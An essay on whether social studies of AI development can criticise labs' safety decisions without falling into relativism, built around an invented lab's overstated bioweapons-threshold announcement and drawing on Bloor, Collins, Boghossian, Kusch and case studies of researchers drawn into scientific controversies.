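# Can social studies of AI development criticise safety decisions without relativism?

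## What do social studies of AI development examine, and why does relativism arise?

Social studies of AI development examine how the people who build AI systems work, whom they trust, what their employers reward, and how they agree that a model is safe enough to release. Many of the researchers work in science and technology studies (STS), which studies science and technology as social activities. They often trace a company's safety decisions to money, reputation or the culture of a team. The worry is that these explanations leave no room for asking whether the model is dangerous.

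In an invented example, a company plans to launch an AI model on a Thursday. On the Monday, it announces that the model is below its danger threshold for biological weapons, meaning that the model would not give someone without biology training enough help to make one. Its evidence is a trial in which sixty untrained volunteers wrote plans for producing a known pathogen, half using only the internet and half using the internet and the model. The company had set the threshold beforehand at twice the internet-only group's score, and the group with the model scored 1.6 times that group's score. Later, a sociologist interviews the staff and learns that a large customer's contract named that Thursday as the launch date. She also learns that two testers had asked for another two weeks to repeat the trial on the final model, because the volunteers had used an earlier version, but their manager refused.

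### Three questions about one announcement

The company's statement that the model was below the threshold may have had several causes. One possible cause is the contract. Citing it would be an interest explanation, which explains a claim or decision by what its makers stood to gain or lose. Another possible cause is the figure of 1.6, since most of the staff may sincerely have thought that it settled the matter.

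Whether the evidence supports the announcement is a question about the trial, not the contract. A claim is well supported when the evidence behind it would probably have looked different had the claim been false. Here, that depends on whether thirty people in each group are enough to tell 1.6 from 2, whether the earlier version behaved like the final one, and whether a determined person with weeks to spend would have got more out of the model than a volunteer did in an afternoon.

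Whether the company was right to release the model depends on how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it, what users lose by a delay, and who would be harmed by a mistake. Neither a trial nor a history of the contract can settle these questions.

Why the company released the model when it did, whether its trial was sound, and whether the release was right are separate questions. Suppose the sociologist proves that the contract drove the timing. The model may still be as poor at biology as the company claimed, because a company in a hurry can run a sound trial. Even if the trial was excellent, the release could be wrong, for example because the model is also very good at breaking into computer networks, which a threshold for biology doesn't cover. And if the trial was too weak to support the announcement, the release might still be defensible if the company gave access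 only to a few vetted hospitals and blocked questions about pathogens.

Still, answering one question can help an investigator see where to look for an answer to another. The manager's refusal to allow the fortnight is a good reason to check how far the two versions of the model differed. But the result of that check is a fact about the models, and would be the same if the manager had refused out of laziness.

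### What the labs publish

The invented company in the example is a frontier lab, which means it develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do. A release decision is a lab's decision to deploy, restrict, delay or withhold a model, so the company had options other than launching on the Thursday.

Labs usually make these decisions under a safety framework, a standing policy that lists the capabilities the lab would consider dangerous, the tests it will run for them, and the protections it will add if a model has them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies included safeguards for deployed models. Nine contained capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for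 halting deployment. Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in September 2023, but California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one. Companies also revise their policies, and Anthropic has since replaced the version METR read.

Thresholds are often defined in words. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. "Counterfactual" here means beyond what a novice could have done with the tools available in 2021. A model at that level needs safeguards before deployment. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and it then needs safeguards during development as well. The framework doesn't specify how much assistance is "meaningful", so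 somebody at the lab has to decide which test result would count, as the invented lab did when it chose a factor of two.

When a lab releases a model, it normally publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, safeguards and risk judgements. System cards developed from model cards, which were short notes on a model's intended uses and test data. Anthropic's 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models is 124 pages long. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and found them strongest where an outside reader could follow the reasoning from test result to threshold to safeguard to decision. But much of the evidence that matters most to a decision stays inside the lab.

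A safety claim is a statement about a model's dangerous capabilities, its safeguards or the risk that remains. The Monday announcement is a claim about capability. Testers can only report the capabilities they managed to get out of a model. OpenAI cautioned in the system card for its o1 model that its results were a lower bound, since better prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal more. Samadi recounts that Anthropic had the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the relevant weapons threshold, but it couldn't rule that out, so it released the model with the stronger protections. The invented lab had a result short of its threshold and doubts about the version tested, but it announced only that the model was "below" the threshold.

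Claims about safeguards are about the product people will use. If a lab claims that a filter stops nearly all requests for help with pathogens, testers can check by trying to get such requests past it. We would learn almost nothing about the filter from the volunteers' plans.

Claims about remaining risk depend on both a model's capability and its safeguards. In its report on Muse Spark, for example, Meta judged that the model had probably reached a high-risk level in chemistry and biology before any safeguards, and that its safeguards reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level for use in its Meta AI service. Calling the risk "acceptable" gives an estimate of how much danger is left, which evidence can support or undermine. It also expresses a view about how much danger people should put up with, which bears on whether the release was right. A journalist who reports the Monday announcement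 as "lab finds new model safe" has turned a claim about capability into one about remaining risk, without any evidence about safeguards.

### How sociologists approach such a case

STS researchers work mostly from observation, interviews and documents. At the invented lab, an observer might sit in on the meeting where the manager turned down the request for a fortnight. Interviews would show how the testers understood the refusal, and drafts of the system card might show when "we found no sign that" became "the model is below". Each method has limits. Interviewees remember events as neater than they were, and a lab chooses which documents an outsider sees.

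The sociology of scientific knowledge (SSK) is the part of STS that explains the content of scientific beliefs as well as the institutions of science. Someone studying institutions would ask who at the lab has the authority to stop a launch. Someone working in SSK would also ask how a doubling of the score came to count as dangerous, and why everyone read 1.6 as a pass.

Most scholars once rejected that second kind of question. Shapin (1995), an early practitioner of SSK, recalls in *Here and Everywhere*, his survey of the field, that scholars in about 1970 readily accepted social explanations of scientific error and of how science organised itself, but almost none accepted a sociology of genuine scientific knowledge. They thought evidence explained good science. The change came largely from Britain. In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007), Bloor describes the Science Studies Unit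 at the University of Edinburgh, whose first three appointments were Bloor for philosophy, Barry Barnes for sociology and Shapin for history. All three had scientific training, and Bloor insists that they were not hostile to science.

Their central point was that social relations are part of how anybody comes to know anything. Shapin observes that the director of a large physics experiment cannot know every part of it directly and must rely on other people. The same is true in the invented lab, where the executive who signed the announcement never watched a volunteer at work. He trusted the testers, and the testers trusted the biologists who marked the plans. If the trial was a good one, trust, training and a division of labour helped to make it good. On this view, it is a mistake to treat "the social" as something that contaminates knowledge from outside.

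### The dilemma

The finding about the contract sounds damaging, but it is hard to explain why. One answer is that the announcement had a social cause, and that having a social cause discredits a claim.

But if a social cause is enough to discredit a claim, every claim can be discredited. The two testers who wanted a fortnight may come from biosecurity, a field in which people earn respect by spotting dangers. Outside experts who examine the trial have their own teachers, funders and friends. The sociologist has a career to advance, and perhaps a publisher who would like an exposé, so her report on the contract would be discredited along with the announcement.

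This problem is much older than AI. In *A New Concept of Ideology?* (1930), Max Horkheimer examined Karl Mannheim's sociology of knowledge. As Horkheimer presents it, Mannheim held that political parties had used the idea of ideology to discredit their opponents by tracing the opponents' views to their place in society. This no longer discredited opponents once the parties had to admit that their own views had a place in society too. Bloor later made this admission a requirement of his programme for SSK. Its explanations had to apply to sociology itself, or else, in a phrase reproduced in the lecture slides *The ‘strong programme’ and scientific anti-realism*, "sociology would be a standing refutation of its own theories".

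So perhaps social causes never discredit a claim. The sociologist's own report would then not be discredited by its social causes, but she seems to be left with nothing critical to say. She can neutrally describe the contract, the manager's refusal and the testers' alarm, but she can't help a reader decide whether to believe the announcement. Freedman (2005) describes Bloor's version of SSK, the Strong Programme, as "exclusively descriptive" because it aims to explain why people hold their beliefs. Some sociologists are content with that, but others, as Shapin reports, want to expose science or change it, and description alone is not enough for them.

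One obvious reply is that some social causes undermine a claim and others don't. A contract that cuts a trial short looks like a distortion, meaning an influence that makes a claim or decision less responsive to the evidence or to the interests of those at risk. Training in how to run a trial is just as social, but it usually has the opposite effect. This is surely the right approach, but it requires a standard for judging how well a claim responds to the evidence, and people learn their standards from other people. The lab's testers might have learned theirs in computer science departments, where a trial of sixty people looks large, while an outside critic learned hers in drug research, where it looks tiny. The trial would then meet the testers' standard but not the critic's, which leaves open whether there is a further fact about which of them is right.

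"Relativism" can refer to two different positions. Methodological relativism means setting aside whether a belief is true when explaining why people hold it. Epistemic relativism is the view that evidence justifies a belief only relative to a set of standards, and that no set is absolutely correct.

A methodological relativist at the invented lab would put the same questions to the staff who thought the model safe and to the two who had doubts, without deciding in advance who was right. Bloor, in his conversation with Briatte, calls this attitude "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs. An epistemic relativist goes much further and holds that the announcement is supported by the testers' standard but not by the critic's, and that there is nothing more to find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* lists as one assumption behind this position that nobody can show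 their own standards to be superior without arguing in a circle.

Philosophers and sociologists disagree about whether SSK's symmetry principle, which is to explain true and false beliefs by the same types of cause, pushes its users from the first position into the second. The definitions alone don't commit them to that move. In *Introduction*, his primer for a handbook on relativism, Kusch points out that methodological relativism leaves open the possibility that one side is, absolutely, on the right track. A sociologist can use it when interviewing everyone at the lab and still think that thirty people in a group were too few.

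## Does explaining scientific beliefs socially imply relativism?

A social explanation of a belief doesn't imply epistemic relativism. Bloor and his Edinburgh colleague Barnes defended both, but they needed a separate argument for relativism, about whether anyone can justify their standards without circular reasoning. That argument is far more contestable than the rule of explaining true and false beliefs in the same way, and a sociologist of AI labs can follow the rule without accepting the argument.

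### Bloor's four tenets

Bloor set out the Strong Programme in his 1976 book *Knowledge and Social Imagery* as four tenets, whose wording Iseda reproduces in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*. They require the sociologist to look for the conditions that bring a belief about (causality), to explain true and rational beliefs as well as false and irrational ones (impartiality), to use the same types of cause for both (symmetry), and to apply all of this to sociology (reflexivity). Bloor wrote that there would "naturally" be other types of cause besides social ones, and that these cooperate with the social ones.

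A sociologist can be impartial without being symmetrical. Suppose she explains the two testers' doubts by the difference between the model they tested and the final one, and the manager's confidence by his bonus. She is impartial because she explains both beliefs, but she isn't symmetrical because she explains the testers' belief by evidence and the manager's by self-interest. To be symmetrical, she would also have to ask what evidence the manager had and what the testers had learned to worry about in their careers.

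Bloor opposed dividing explanations so that reason accounts for what people get right and society for what they get wrong. The philosopher Larry Laudan stated this division as a rule in 1977, the year after Bloor's book appeared. As quoted in Freedman (2005), *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain*, the rule is that sociology may explain a belief only if the belief's rational merits can't. Mannheim and the sociologist Robert Merton had earlier exempted natural science from the social influences they saw at work on other beliefs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*. Anyone who applied Laudan's division to the invented lab would have to know who was wrong before she began, and nobody knows that on the Monday of the announcement.

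### What symmetry leaves open

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent more than forty years following physicists' search for gravitational waves, explains symmetry with a religious example. In *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism* (2014), Collins compares two groups in Ireland. Many people in the South believe that the bread and wine of the Mass become the body and blood of Christ, while many in the North believe that they only represent them. An external explanation of either belief cites the group's history and its members' upbringing. An internal explanation says that the belief is true and that the believers can perceive this directly, or nearly so. Collins tabulates the combinations, which come to this:

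| Explanation of the first group's belief | Explanation of the second group's belief | Who can be right |
|---|---|---|
| External | External | The first group, the second group or neither |
| External | Internal | Only the second group |
| Internal | External | Only the first group |
| Internal | Internal | Impossible, because the beliefs conflict |

The top row is the symmetrical case, where both beliefs have external explanations. Even if upbringing fully explains why Southerners believe that the bread changes, the bread may still change. Collins also explains his own disbelief externally, by his upbringing as a scientifically minded atheist. Debunking happens in the mixed rows, where an internal explanation makes one group right and the other therefore wrong.

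Symmetry alone therefore does not discredit a belief. If the sociologist explains the manager's confidence by the customer's contract, and the testers' doubts by their years in biosecurity, she leaves open whether the model is below its danger threshold. To discredit the announcement, she needs a further premise, such as that the contract would have led to the same announcement whatever the trial had found.

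Collins prefers the top row because scientists perceive very little directly. Like Shapin, he stresses how much even specialists have to take on trust. He accepts that once a field almost entirely agrees on a view, a researcher might reasonably take it as given, though he doubts she would learn much by doing so. Safety claims about a new model are far from that level of agreement.

Collins calls his approach methodological relativism: the researcher should act as though the natural world had no effect on what people come to believe about it. Bloor doesn't go that far. In his conversation with Briatte, he calls Collins a methodological idealist and says it is "completely indefensible" to read the Strong Programme as denying that evidence influences scientists. In his encyclopedia entry, *Sociology of knowledge* (Bloor, 1998), he describes reasoning and sense experience as necessary but not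 sufficient for scientific knowledge, with conventions and institutions supplying the rest.

### Does the evidence belong in the explanation?

The Belgian physicist Jean Bricmont thought that methodological relativism left out part of what causes scientific beliefs. In *Science studies* (1997), he compared belief in Newton's theories with belief in astrology. People accepted Newton's theories partly for political and theological reasons, but also because there was good evidence for them. Belief in astrology might have a purely social explanation, because there is no good evidence for it. So a complete explanation has to treat the two beliefs differently. Bricmont also concluded that a sociologist can't work out how far evidence, rather than fashion or prestige, persuaded a group of physicists without making some judgement about the physics.

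Collins replied in *What's wrong with relativism?* (1998) with a case from the history of physics. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's movement through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light, and found none. Dayton Miller later built what people then considered the most sensitive instrument of its kind, reported a movement of 11 kilometres per second, and won a prize from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Physicists now know that Miller was wrong because special relativity is right. But those who sided with Michelson and Morley at the time didn't know this in the way physicists do now, so it can't be why they took that side. It is circular to explain how an argument ended by citing its outcome. And a sociologist who had to find Miller's mistake would need to know more physics than Miller did, which Collins thought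 absurd.

The same problem arises in disputes that are still going on. One group reported that its detectors had picked up gravitational waves from a supernova in 1987. According to the physics of the day, producing the signal would have required 2,400 suns to be converted completely into gravitational waves. The group agreed that this was incredible but stood by its data, and almost everyone else thought the result was wrong. Collins said that to side with the majority in his explanation, he would have had to claim to be a better physicist than many of the people he was studying.

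Collins is right that an explanation shouldn't cite the truth of the winning theory. But Bricmont wanted explanations to cite evidence, which is available before anybody knows the outcome. A historian can cite Michelson and Morley's readings without hindsight, because they were available in 1887. She can also cite Miller's readings when she explains why he got his prize, so both sides are treated symmetrically.

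Collins seems to accept this when pressed. Iseda recounts Collins's dispute with a critic, Franklin, about the physicist Joseph Weber, who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves. Collins had found that other physicists decided whom to believe by such things as an experimenter's personality, nationality and reputation for running a large laboratory. Franklin pointed to technical reasons for rejecting Weber's result, such as an error in his data analysis and other groups' failure to reproduce the result using his type of algorithm. Collins answered that he had never called the physicists unreasonable and was arguing that "'reasonableness' is a social category".

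Part of Bricmont's objection still holds. When a sociologist reports that the staff thought a ratio of 1.6 settled the matter, she is describing the evidence as they saw it. She might also learn from interviews and the lab's record with earlier models whether they would have made the same announcement if the ratio had been 2.4, and she needs no biology to understand the answer. But to find out whether the ratio would have been 2.4 if the model had been dangerous, she needs help from biologists and statisticians, or has to learn much of their work herself. A symmetrical history can show whether the staff responded to the ratio, but not whether the ratio was a good guide to the danger.

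### Are all social causes of the same type?

Freedman instead objects that symmetry makes for poor explanations. She agrees with Barnes and Bloor that standards of rationality are social products, like table manners. But people use these standards to decide what to believe, so the standards are among the causes of belief. In her example, she sees a bird on a windowsill one morning and believes that it is there. The next day she remembers that she was wide awake and that the light was good, and concludes that there really was a bird. Her belief about the bird hasn't changed, but her commitment to a standard of reliable observation is now also one of its causes.

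Freedman then asks what "the same type of cause" could mean. If a commitment to a standard counts as the same type of cause as a grudge or a mind-altering drug, because everything is ultimately social, then all causes are of one type and the symmetry principle is uninformative. If types are narrower, some beliefs have a type of cause that others lack, and the principle is false.

This works against only half of the principle, I think one of her own cases suggests.

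She describes a rape survivor whose religious community holds her responsible for the attack, and who blames herself because this is the only rational conclusion by the community's standards. The belief is false, but a commitment to a standard explains it, just as such commitments explain many true beliefs. So the same types of cause produce both true and false beliefs. But they don't equally produce beliefs that meet a group's standards and beliefs that violate them, because following those standards correctly can only lead to beliefs that meet them.

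A critic of the invented lab needs this distinction. Suppose the lab's written procedure requires a trial on the final version of the model. The testers who asked for another fortnight were following the procedure, and the manager who refused because of the launch date wasn't. Both actions had social causes, but a researcher can tell these causes apart without deciding whether the procedure is correct in any absolute sense. Iseda would have sociologists also explain why some communities are better than others at predicting and controlling things, as they might explain why one country has less crime than another. At an AI lab, they would look for arrangements that stop a launch date from influencing a test result.

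### The argument for epistemic relativism

None of this makes evidence relative to a group. Barnes and Bloor argued for that conclusion in a 1982 paper, and Kusch, in *Relativism in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge Revisited*, quotes its main passages. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every belief, true or false, has specific local causes that make it credible to the people who hold it.
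2. This applies to people's standards for judging beliefs as well.
3. Anyone who defends a standard must eventually stop at some principle or supposed fact, or else argue in a circle.
4. The stopping point has only local credibility, and a circular defence assumes what it was meant to prove.
5. So it makes no sense to call a standard "really rational as distinct from merely locally accepted as such".

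Symmetry contributes only to the first two steps, and Barnes and Bloor said explicitly that the first step doesn't make all beliefs equally true. The third and fourth steps are a general argument about justification that doesn't depend on sociology. The conclusion also needs the premise that a standard is correct only if somebody can defend it without circular reasoning or relying on local credibility, which the passages don't state. A statistician could accept the first four steps and still hold that thirty people per group is too few to tell 1.6 from 2, even if she couldn't prove the rules of statistics to a determined opponent. According to Freedman, the reverse inference fails too, since relativism doesn't imply that all beliefs have the same types of cause.

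The philosopher Paul Boghossian argued against epistemic relativism in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006). A relativist appeals to a set of principles about what justifies what, which Boghossian (2007) calls an "epistemic system".

Boghossian reconstructed the circularity argument before criticising it, and Kusch sets out the steps. When we meet a rival system, we must justify keeping our own. We can only do so with our own principles, but under those principles we can't defend a principle by using it. So we can't justifiably believe that our system is better. This version then explicitly includes the missing premise that if there were absolute facts about what justifies what, we could come to have justified beliefs about them. It concludes that there are no such facts.

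Boghossian rejects the demand at the start. He argues that we need to defend our system only if the rival is impressive enough to make us legitimately doubt our own, and that the ban on circular defences covers only principles that have already become doubtful. Until then, everyone has what he calls a "blind" entitlement to use the system they find themselves with.

Boghossian also argues that relativists can't say that someone ought not to hold a belief. "Otto's belief in ghosts is unjustified" implies that Otto ought not to hold it. Boghossian thinks that a relativist must replace this with "according to the system I accept, Otto's belief in ghosts is unjustified", which only describes a system. Otto could agree with that and go on believing in ghosts. Similarly, the invented lab could agree that its trial was too small by the standards of drug research.

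Finally, Boghossian doubts that people's systems differ as deeply as relativists suppose. Relativists often cite Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, who relied on Scripture about the heavens where Galileo relied on his telescope. Boghossian replies that Bellarmine used his own eyes to see that the sun was shining, so a basic principle that ruled out observing the heavens would have been arbitrary. He thinks it more charitable to suppose that Bellarmine believed he had evidence that the Bible was the word of God. In that case, the two men shared their basic principles and disagreed about the evidence.

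### Denying absolutes without giving up standards

Bloor thinks this misdescribes relativism, which for him is only the denial that knowledge is absolute. He told Briatte that absolute knowledge would be certain, unqualified and eternal, whereas scientific knowledge is partial and open to revision. He rejects "anything goes", and says critics invented the idea that his school considered all ways of knowing equally valid. According to Kusch, Bloor answers that if absolutists may use circular arguments, so may relativists and the supporters of any other system. He raises a similar objection to blind entitlement.

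This definition makes relativism very easy to accept. Bloor holds that everybody must be either a relativist or an absolutist, while Paksi objects that there are other positions. A sociologist might think the lab's trial was too small, whatever anyone's standards, but admit she could be mistaken. Bloor's definition makes her a relativist because she doesn't claim certainty, while Boghossian's makes her an absolutist because she thinks the fact doesn't depend on people's standards. Her position is coherent and is enough for her to criticise the lab.

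*Pursuing consistency in relativist sociology of scientific knowledge* (1998) uses the philosopher Roy Bhaskar's terms to describe a similar combination of realism about the world, a modest relativism about knowledge, and rational judgement between competing accounts. The sociologist John Abraham took a realist approach to drug regulation. Admitting that we might be wrong doesn't imply the stronger claim of 1982, that standards are never more than locally accepted.

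Kusch defends something closer to the bolder claim. In his view, Boghossian confuses a statement's content with the conditions that make the statement possible. A community's training and past decisions make it possible to say "the trial was too small", but the sentence is about the trial. A relativist can therefore say it without adding "according to my standards", and can mean that the lab ought not to have relied on the trial. If relativists had to mention their system every time, Kusch adds, absolutists would have to mention theirs, and would face the same difficulty.

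He also rejects the picture of a system built on a few basic principles. People judge a new case by comparing it with earlier cases they accept as good examples, and the earlier cases never completely settle the new one. This fairly describes how the invented lab chose a factor of two, which no earlier case required.

Kusch thinks Boghossian also gets Bellarmine wrong. In the astronomy of the time, the heavens and the Earth obeyed different laws, and nobody could yet observe the Earth's movement. Bellarmine concluded that the matter was in doubt, and that "in a case of doubt" one had to follow Scripture as the Church Fathers explained it. He had reasons for his distinction, even if few people would accept them today. Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021) similarly argue that Bellarmine and Galileo had different but equally rational procedures for settling the dispute, and that neither could justify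 his procedure without circularity. They conclude only that no absolute fact determines which man proceeded more rationally, and don't deny that there are absolute facts about evidence in general.

This limited relativism is harder to dismiss than the general kind because it concerns what people should do when the evidence is inconclusive. Bellarmine had a rule for such cases, and so do people who assess AI models.

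### Two assessors and one trial

Suppose two assessors read the report of the invented lab's trial. They agree that the measured ratio of 1.6 is compatible with a true ratio anywhere between about 1.1 and 2.3, and that the final model may behave differently from the one tested. The cautious assessor thinks a lab should treat a model as dangerous until somebody shows it is safe. She would hold the model back because the trial hasn't ruled out a ratio of 2. The permissive assessor thinks a lab should hold a model back only if somebody has shown it is dangerous. Since the trial hasn't shown a ratio of 2 either, he would release it.

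A methodological relativist would ask how the assessors came by their rules. Perhaps the cautious assessor trained in drug regulation, and the permissive assessor in software, where companies often release a product and fix it later. Both explanations are external in Collins's sense, and either assessor could be right. Bricmont's contrast between Newton and astrology doesn't help to choose between the assessors, since the same evidence goes into both explanations. Freedman's distinction does help with an executive who favoured the cautious rule until she saw the result, then switched to the permissive one. Commitment to a standard explains the assessors' conclusions but not her switch.

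For Barnes and Bloor, each assessor follows a rule that some group accepts, and neither rule is "really" the rational one. A relativist like Kusch could still side with the cautious assessor and say so without qualification. Boghossian would probably ask whether the two rules are basic. The cautious assessor might defend her rule by saying that a pathogen could kill thousands while a delay costs a few weeks' sales, and the permissive assessor might reply that a delay would hold up medical research. If so, they agree about what the trial shows and are arguing about which mistake would be worse.

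Weighing mistakes in this way needn't be relativism. *Boghossian Report, Appiah, and relativism, redux* (Leiter, 2026) discusses a recent exchange about the humanities in which Boghossian defined relativism as the view that "epistemic values are always relative to nonepistemic values", meaning moral or practical ones. An assessor who demands more proof when more lives are at stake doesn't have to believe that. The stakes affect how much proof she wants before a release, but they don't change the trial's estimate that the ratio is between 1.1 and 2.3.

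All of these positions let a critic hold a lab to its own standards. Suppose the lab's policy is to treat a model as dangerous until tests rule this out. If the lab releases a model on the grounds that nobody has shown it to be dangerous, it breaks that policy, and the critic can point this out without agreeing with the policy. But a lab can avoid this criticism by adopting a lax policy, and Kusch's account of precedents suggests that it could also argue that the policy's wording covers what it did. The critic would then have to look at how the lab applied the same words to earlier models.

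Anyone can also criticise a decision by shared standards, and such criticism can be severe. Both assessors accept the range from 1.1 to 2.3, but neither can infer from it that the model is "below" the threshold, as the lab announced. Even the permissive rule supports only the statement that nobody has shown the model to be above the threshold. The lab therefore claimed too much by both assessors' standards, and a relativist can say this as firmly as Boghossian can. The relativist may add that the assessors' agreement has social causes, but this does not help a lab that accepts the same standards.

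The positions differ when the lab rejects the critic's standards. Suppose the lab openly adopts the permissive rule, applies it consistently, and announces only what the rule supports. On Boghossian's position, the critic can say the lab is mistaken about what its evidence justifies, even if nobody there agrees. On Barnes and Bloor's view, she can condemn the release by her own standards and try to persuade others to adopt them, but she can't claim that those standards bind the lab regardless of what anyone accepts. Methodological relativism is a rule for explaining beliefs, so it doesn't settle which position is right. Whether a researcher should take sides during a dispute is a separate question.

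In practice, the absolutist's extra claim may not help him much. He still has to give the lab a reason to change its mind, and the lab, too, is blindly entitled to its own system until he offers an alternative impressive enough to make it doubt that system. He might do better to accuse the lab of being arbitrary, as Boghossian did with Bellarmine. A lab that wants proof of safety before it connects an outside program to its network, but proof of danger before it holds back a model, ought to be able to explain the difference. A relativist who values consistency can make the same accusation. Either should first find out whether the lab has an explanation, since Bellarmine turned out to have one.

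## Must a social researcher stay neutral in a live safety dispute?

A social researcher who studies a live safety dispute should put the same questions to both sides, but she can still say which side has the better evidence. She also can't expect to stay outside the dispute, because the people in it will use her work whatever she intended.

### Three researchers who were drawn in

Scott, Richards and Martin (1990), in *Captives of Controversy*, described what happened when each of them tried to study a public scientific dispute symmetrically.

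Pam Scott studied the Australian Animal Health Laboratory, which the government built to diagnose livestock diseases that the country had so far avoided. In 1981, farmers learned that CSIRO, the national science agency, had permission to bring live foot-and-mouth virus into the laboratory. An outbreak would have closed Australia's export market for meat and livestock. Scott had no stake in the outcome and no veterinary expertise. CSIRO let her see its files on condition that it cleared anything she wrote. The agency's supporters had called the farmers emotional and unscientific, and Scott showed that politics and values had shaped the agency's decisions too. The farmers' side circulated her papers and invited her to give talks, while the laboratory's supporters called her work partisan.

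Brian Martin studied the dispute over adding fluoride to drinking water. He interviewed 11 leading Australian supporters and 6 leading opponents, then sent them all a draft. Five of the opponents sent comments. Only two supporters responded, one to say he wanted nothing to do with the article and the other to ask Martin not to mention him.

Evelleen Richards studied the claim by the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron that very large doses of vitamin C could control cancer. Two Mayo Clinic trials had negative results, which Pauling and Cameron disputed. Richards compared how doctors judged vitamin C with how they judged two mainstream cancer drugs. One of the Mayo Clinic's oncologists praised the first part of her paper but condemned the part about orthodox cancer treatment as a diatribe. Pauling and Cameron gave her an office and access to their private letters, and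 Pauling later cited her in lectures on the Mayo Clinic "fraud". After a newspaper reported her research, members of the public wrote to her, some asking for advice about their medication.

Scott and colleagues concluded that a symmetrical analysis is "almost always more useful to the side with less scientific credibility". Treating both sides equally raises the standing of people whom most experts have dismissed and lowers that of the experts.

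Symmetry wasn't the only influence in these cases, though. Scott's first informant was an opponent of the laboratory. Martin had a colleague who was a prominent critic of fluoridation, and one of the supporters of fluoridation he interviewed had already seen a report of his talk about the suppression of its critics. In a fourth case, two sociologists claimed to be studying the alternative cancer treatment laetrile symmetrically, but they ended up providing material for the American Cancer Society's campaign against it. Scott and colleagues attribute this to the sociologists separating facts from values too sharply to be really symmetrical. But if every study that helps the experts is judged not to have been symmetrical, no case can count against the generalisation that symmetrical studies help the experts' critics.

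The warning that even-handed studies tend to help the side with less expert support is still useful, but that side may be the richer one. *Captivity and Commitment* (Martin, 1998) discusses a case imagined by the sociologist Malcolm Ashmore, in which dying smokers sue a tobacco company. Medical experts support the smokers, so an even-handed study would probably help the company. Martin had faced a similar problem in practice when he and a colleague wanted to study repetitive strain injury in a way that would help injured workers. Experts at the time supported the workers, and the two researchers concluded that companies and governments trying to limit payments were more likely to use such a study.

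A frontier lab could be on either side of this divide. At the invented lab, the announcement carries the company's authority, so an even-handed history would probably help the two testers who had doubts. But if most outside biologists thought the model dangerous and the lab disagreed, an even-handed history would help the lab.

### Neutral methods and lopsided effects

Collins (1991), in *Captives and victims*, agreed with almost all of this, including the point that participants will think a neutral analyst favours the underdog. He rejected only the conclusion that trying to be neutral is pointless. He saw neutrality as a rule about how to do research, which a researcher can follow even when she knows the results will help one side. Governments tend to call sociologists who find more poverty than officials admit subversive, and he thought sociologists would be foolish to accept the label.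 He worried that charlatans might exploit his own research on parapsychology. He said a researcher who expects her work to cause harm can drop the project, but the expected harm shouldn't change how she carries it out.

Martin, Richards and Scott replied in *Who's a captive? Who's a victim?* that a method can't be separated so sharply from its effect on the dispute. A researcher who treats both sides symmetrically gets more documents and interviews from the critics of orthodoxy, so her evidence is lopsided before she starts writing. And if she knows which side a method usually helps, she takes a position by choosing that method.

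The first point is the stronger one, because lopsided evidence makes a study worse even by Collins's standard. It may also disadvantage the side that cooperates. Richards noticed that Pauling's letters exposed his motives to close scrutiny, while his opponents revealed only what they chose to. Similarly, if worried testers at an AI lab hand over their messages and executives offer only press statements, the testers may come across as the ones with ambitions and grudges. The researcher can at least report who refused to talk to her, and avoid treating missing documents as evidence that someone had no such motives.

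The second point shows that choosing a method can be a political act, but that doesn't make the findings wrong. Similarly, a doctor can know which company will profit from a trial and still run it fairly.

Neither point implies that researchers should take sides. Collins and others later read the 1990 paper as a call to do so, and Martin had to explain that it was mainly about what participants do with research.

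### Does neutrality disarm criticism?

The political theorist Langdon Winner made a different complaint in *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* (1993). He thought social constructivists, who explain a technology by the choices of the groups that shaped it, paid too little attention to how it then affected people's lives. By concentrating on the groups that had a say, they also overlooked those that had none, and they were reluctant to judge any of it. *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* replied that leading constructivists, such as Wiebe Bijker, were increasingly aware of practical problems. But Winner's point about absent groups applies directly to the invented lab. The people who would catch a disease made with the model's help weren't at the meeting where the manager refused the extra fortnight, so a sociologist who only follows the participants will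 never come across them.

William Lynch, a historian and sociologist of science, argues that the symmetry principle rules out ideology critique. A critic of ideology tries to show that people hold a false or misleading belief because it serves somebody's power. She might argue that staff at a lab are wrong to believe rapid release makes the world safer, and that they believe it because it suits the investors. The symmetry principle lets her explain the belief by the investors' interests, but not treat it as false while explaining it.

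Lynch is right that a purely symmetrical study can't support this criticism. But symmetry applies only to explaining the belief, so the researcher can also examine, with specialists if necessary, whether rapid release does make the world safer. If she doesn't, that is her choice, and she should tell her readers that she has not assessed the belief.

In *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (2004), Bruno Latour, one of the founders of science studies, worried that the field's methods could be used against everything, whereas Winner had thought them too weak to criticise anything. Latour quoted a Republican strategist's advice to keep "the lack of scientific certainty" about global warming in the public mind. He had spent years showing how uncertain facts are while scientists are still establishing them, and he wondered whether he had helped to make this kind of argument respectable.

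Latour also described a trick that critics play without noticing. They treat things they don't believe in, such as religion, as projections of people's wishes. Then they explain people's behaviour by things they do believe in, such as economics or genetics, and never ask how those came to be accepted. They would be horrified if anyone treated the things they love the same way. Latour denied that he was recanting. The aim, he wrote, had been "never to get away from facts but closer to them". He wanted critics to add to what we know about a fact, including everything that people had to bring together to establish it.

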